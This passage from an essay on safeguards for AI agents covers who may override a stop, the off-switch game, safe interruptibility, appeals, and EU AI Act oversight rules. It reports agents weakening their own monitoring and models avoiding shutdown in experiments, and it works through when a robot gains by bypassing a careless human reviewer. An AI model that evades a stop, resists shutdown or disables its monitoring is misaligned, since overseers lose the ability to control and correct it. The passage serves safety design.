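Handing control back automatically after a recovery suits a competent pilot. But after a full stop, an AI agent still has the same model and instructions, so it may well repeat the mistake. Whoever restarts it should first find out why it stopped. For an overnight job, the operator can approve some restarts in advance, such as after a lost network connection.

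### Keeping the safeguard out of the agent's reach

Rules about who may overrule or switch off a safeguard have no effect if the agent can edit the safeguard's settings. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken their monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

Clearer instructions would help, but requiring a separate permission to change the monitoring is more reliable. An agent whose account lacks that permission can't change the monitoring even if it misreads an instruction. The engineer who assigns the work shouldn't automatically have the permission, because agents often act with the access rights of the person they work for.

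Bloomfield and Rushby give a general argument for this separation, which also underlies runtime assurance. They consider it infeasible to understand an AI's inner workings well enough to have very high confidence in it, so they would guard it with simpler, well-checked parts. Civil designers follow a similar principle when they keep Auto GCAS functionally independent of the autopilot. Some guards need AI themselves, and Bloomfield and Rushby would surround those with simpler guards. For example, a sandbox that blocks the network can limit the damage when a classifier that reads an agent's commands is wrong.

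Mavračić, who runs a company called Symbiotic Dynamics, argues instead that each agent should carry its own rules and enforce them internally. In *Governing AI that actually listens*, an opinion article for a privacy professionals' association, he says a central platform can't supervise thousands of agents that start further agents and act within seconds. His example is a device that decides at 2 a.m. whether to give a patient insulin. A rule in the device might block a risky dose and alert a doctor.

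A distant reviewer would often be too slow, but a check can run on the same device as the agent and still be a separate program that the agent cannot alter. An insulin device, for example, could have a small dose limiter between the AI and the pump. If the AI enforced the limit through its own reasoning, the error that produced the dangerous dose could also lead it to misapply the limit.

**Exemptions.** An exemption from the safeguard should expire automatically, because people forget to cancel exemptions once the work is done. It should expire between stages of the task, so the agent does not lose a permission halfway through a change.

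Koch proposes writing every control as a list of seven items, which also works for an exemption. In the database migration described earlier, the list could be:

- **Who acts:** the migration agent.
- **Action:** deleting a table.
- **What it affects:** the old address table, and no other.
- **Condition:** a test has confirmed that the new table is complete, and it is before 4 p.m. on Tuesday.
- **Decision:** allow.
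- **Evidence:** a log entry with the approver's name, the time and the test result.
- **Responsible owner:** the head of the database team.

Koch's example is a purchasing agent that needs a person's approval for orders above 5,000 euros. It produces an approval token, the requester's identity, a timestamp and a log that nobody can alter. An outsider should be able to establish from such records which rule applied, whether the safeguard ran, and who made the decision. The records also help the operator improve the safeguard. If staff override the same rule every day and nothing goes wrong, the rule is probably too strict.

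### The off-switch game

A capable agent might still find a way around an external safeguard, so researchers have asked when it would have no reason to try. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the problem as a game between a human and a robot. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

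Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60 percent chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. The human knows which is true.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | +2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | +10 | 0 | +6 |

Waiting is worth 4 more than the next best choice, because the human stops the action only when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational human. It gains by waiting if it is unsure whether the action will turn out good or bad.

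The result changes if the human makes mistakes. Let p be the robot's probability that the action is good, and q the chance that the human makes the wrong decision. In this example

value of waiting = 10(p − q)

value of acting = 10(2p − 1)

so waiting is better than acting only if q < 1 − p. In other words, the human has to be wrong less often than the robot would be if it acted alone. At 60 percent confidence the robot still waits for a human who errs up to 40 percent of the time, but at 95 percent confidence the limit is 5 percent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it has to do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off-switch.

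People who approve prompts by habit weaken the incentive further. In the experiment described earlier, testers refused only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. Suppose that a reviewer this careless also refuses 3 percent of good actions. A robot that is 95 percent confident its action is good then gets 9.0 by acting and about 8.8 by waiting, so it would do better to bypass the reviewer.

A designer could make the robot less confident. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot needs some uncertainty to keep its off-switch when the human is imperfectly rational. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot more uncertain than its evidence justifies is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

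The game also assumes that asking does not reduce the value of the outcome. In the first example, the robot would stop waiting if a delay reduced that value by more than 4. The game also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. *The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats the original paper's warning that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, consult those sources and only then decide.

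The main objection is that a real agent may not reason like this robot. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why an agent might not defer. It might not value learning, and so place no value on the human's answer. Or it might value learning but be unsure that it would learn what people actually prefer. The game therefore describes an agent that would be safe to switch off, but doesn't show how to train one.

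### Safely interruptible agents

Training can also give an agent a reason to avoid interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and the human has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing for the trip. A trip outside is therefore worth only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although the human still wants it to fetch boxes.

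Their solution is for the agent to learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Some learning methods already do this. Q-learning, a standard method, updates its estimate of an action towards

reward + γ × (value of the best next action)

where γ sets how much later rewards count. A similar method called Sarsa uses the action the agent really takes next. If an interruption forces a bad action, Sarsa counts it against the situation that led there, while Q-learning ignores it. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that a simple change makes Sarsa so as well.

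The proof assumes that the human has specified the right reward. It also requires the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, so an interruption signal must sometimes fail to take effect early in training. For these two methods, the agent must also be able to get from any situation to any other. An AI agent that deletes the only copy of a database violates this last assumption, because it can't return to the earlier state.

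*The Veto Variable* points out that the guarantee depends on the algorithm and holds only in the limit of endless learning. The choice of algorithm matters for AI agents because companies often train language models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the model's behaviour directly. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) classes these methods as not safely interruptible, though a simple change can sometimes fix this. Orseau and Armstrong also left scheduled interruptions unsolved. An agent that knows it will stop at 2 a.m. should bring its work to a safe point first, so it can't ignore the interruption.

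### Whether current models accept a shutdown

Thorstad reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models solved a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The three most capable models, all since superseded, avoided the shutdown and answered further questions in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the avoidance rate fell to zero for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but it was still 72 percent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the shutdown took priority over any other instruction reduced its rate to 2 percent. In a follow-up by a team at Google DeepMind, three leading models completely stopped avoiding the shutdown once the instructions explained how to shut down.

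Thorstad considers this weak evidence that future AI would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. It comes from a single task in which continuing did no harm, and most of the resistance that remained under the clearer instructions came from one model. He also argues that the technical methods for making agents accept shutdown greatly reduce the agents' performance.

The experiment is more relevant to everyday safeguards, where the usual danger is that an agent continues its task after someone has tried to stop it. Clear instructions are easy to add and prevented most of these failures. But at a failure rate of 2 percent, an operator who makes 10,000 stops a year would still have 200 failures, so the stop should also work without the agent's cooperation.

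### Appeal instead of override

The best argument for letting an agent contest a stop is that the agent may know more than the safeguard or the person reviewing the stop. For example, it may have read the whole project when the reviewer has seen only one command. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) showed that an agent with information the human lacks can have good reason to bypass even a perfectly rational human who shares its goals.

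In their example, an assistant has a program that would delete some files for a human. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows whether the program is the old or new type. All four combinations of operating system and program type are equally likely, and not running the program is worth zero.

| | Old program | New program |
|---|---|---|
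| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits and says nothing, a human with version 1.0 refuses to run the program, because running it would be worth −1 on average. A human with version 2.0 agrees, because running it would be worth +2 on average. The average result is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant does better if it runs old programs without asking and waits only with new ones. The average is then (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

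But if the assistant tells the human which type of program it has, the human can approve exactly the two good combinations, and the average becomes (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues proved more generally that if an agent can report everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to a rational human without loss.

When an agent appeals a stop, it presents its evidence, and the stop stays in force until someone with authority decides. Overriding the stop would mean going ahead on its own judgement. If the agent knows something important, an appeal lets the person deciding use that information without giving the agent control of the safeguard.

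However, partial reporting can backfire. Garber and colleagues constructed cases in which allowing the assistant one more message changed its best strategy from always waiting to almost never waiting. An appeal should therefore include all the relevant evidence, and choosing from a few standard reasons may not be enough.

The model also assumes that the agent shares the human's goals and so has no reason to lie. An untrusted agent might present false or selective evidence, which is why Claude Code's classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations. The agent should instead point to something the reviewer can check, such as the file that shows which type of program it is. Operators need to limit the number of appeals, or reviewers will start approving them by habit.

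An appeal takes time, and the delay can cause harm. If a safeguard wrongly blocks the repair of an online shop, the shop loses orders until someone answers the appeal. The operator can reduce these losses by approving certain emergency repairs in advance. In other cases the agent should wait, even though it will sometimes be right that the block is a mistake. An agent that has misunderstood its task will often be just as confident, so the operator can't use confidence to tell whether the agent is right. The F-16 pilot has an override because a recovery lasts only a few seconds, which is too short for anyone to decide an appeal.

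### What the law and standards require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act explicitly requires some AI systems to be designed so that people can stop them. It applies to high-risk systems, which include AI used to select job applicants and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. An ordinary programming agent would usually not count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in 2026.

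The two most relevant points, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, require that the people who oversee a system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". A button that only ends the program might not meet the second requirement if it left a database migration half finished, so the developer would also need to provide a fallback.

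The Act's division of work roughly matches the allocation above. The provider, usually the developer, must design the system so that people can oversee it. The deployer, roughly the operator, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 gives these people power over the AI system but doesn't settle who may switch off an automatic safeguard that supervises that system.

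These duties do not apply yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. EU lawmakers postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. Companies that follow these standards can presume they comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, and the others were still in development.

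International standards leave most of the technical decisions to the operator. Koch examined public descriptions of several, including ISO/IEC 42001 for managing AI within an organisation and the risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency. They cover responsibilities, risk assessment and monitoring but don't specify which actions a safeguard should block. An organisation could therefore comply even if its agent had no meaningful runtime controls. In February 2026, NIST started an initiative on standards for AI agents and published a draft on how agents should identify themselves and obtain authorisation.
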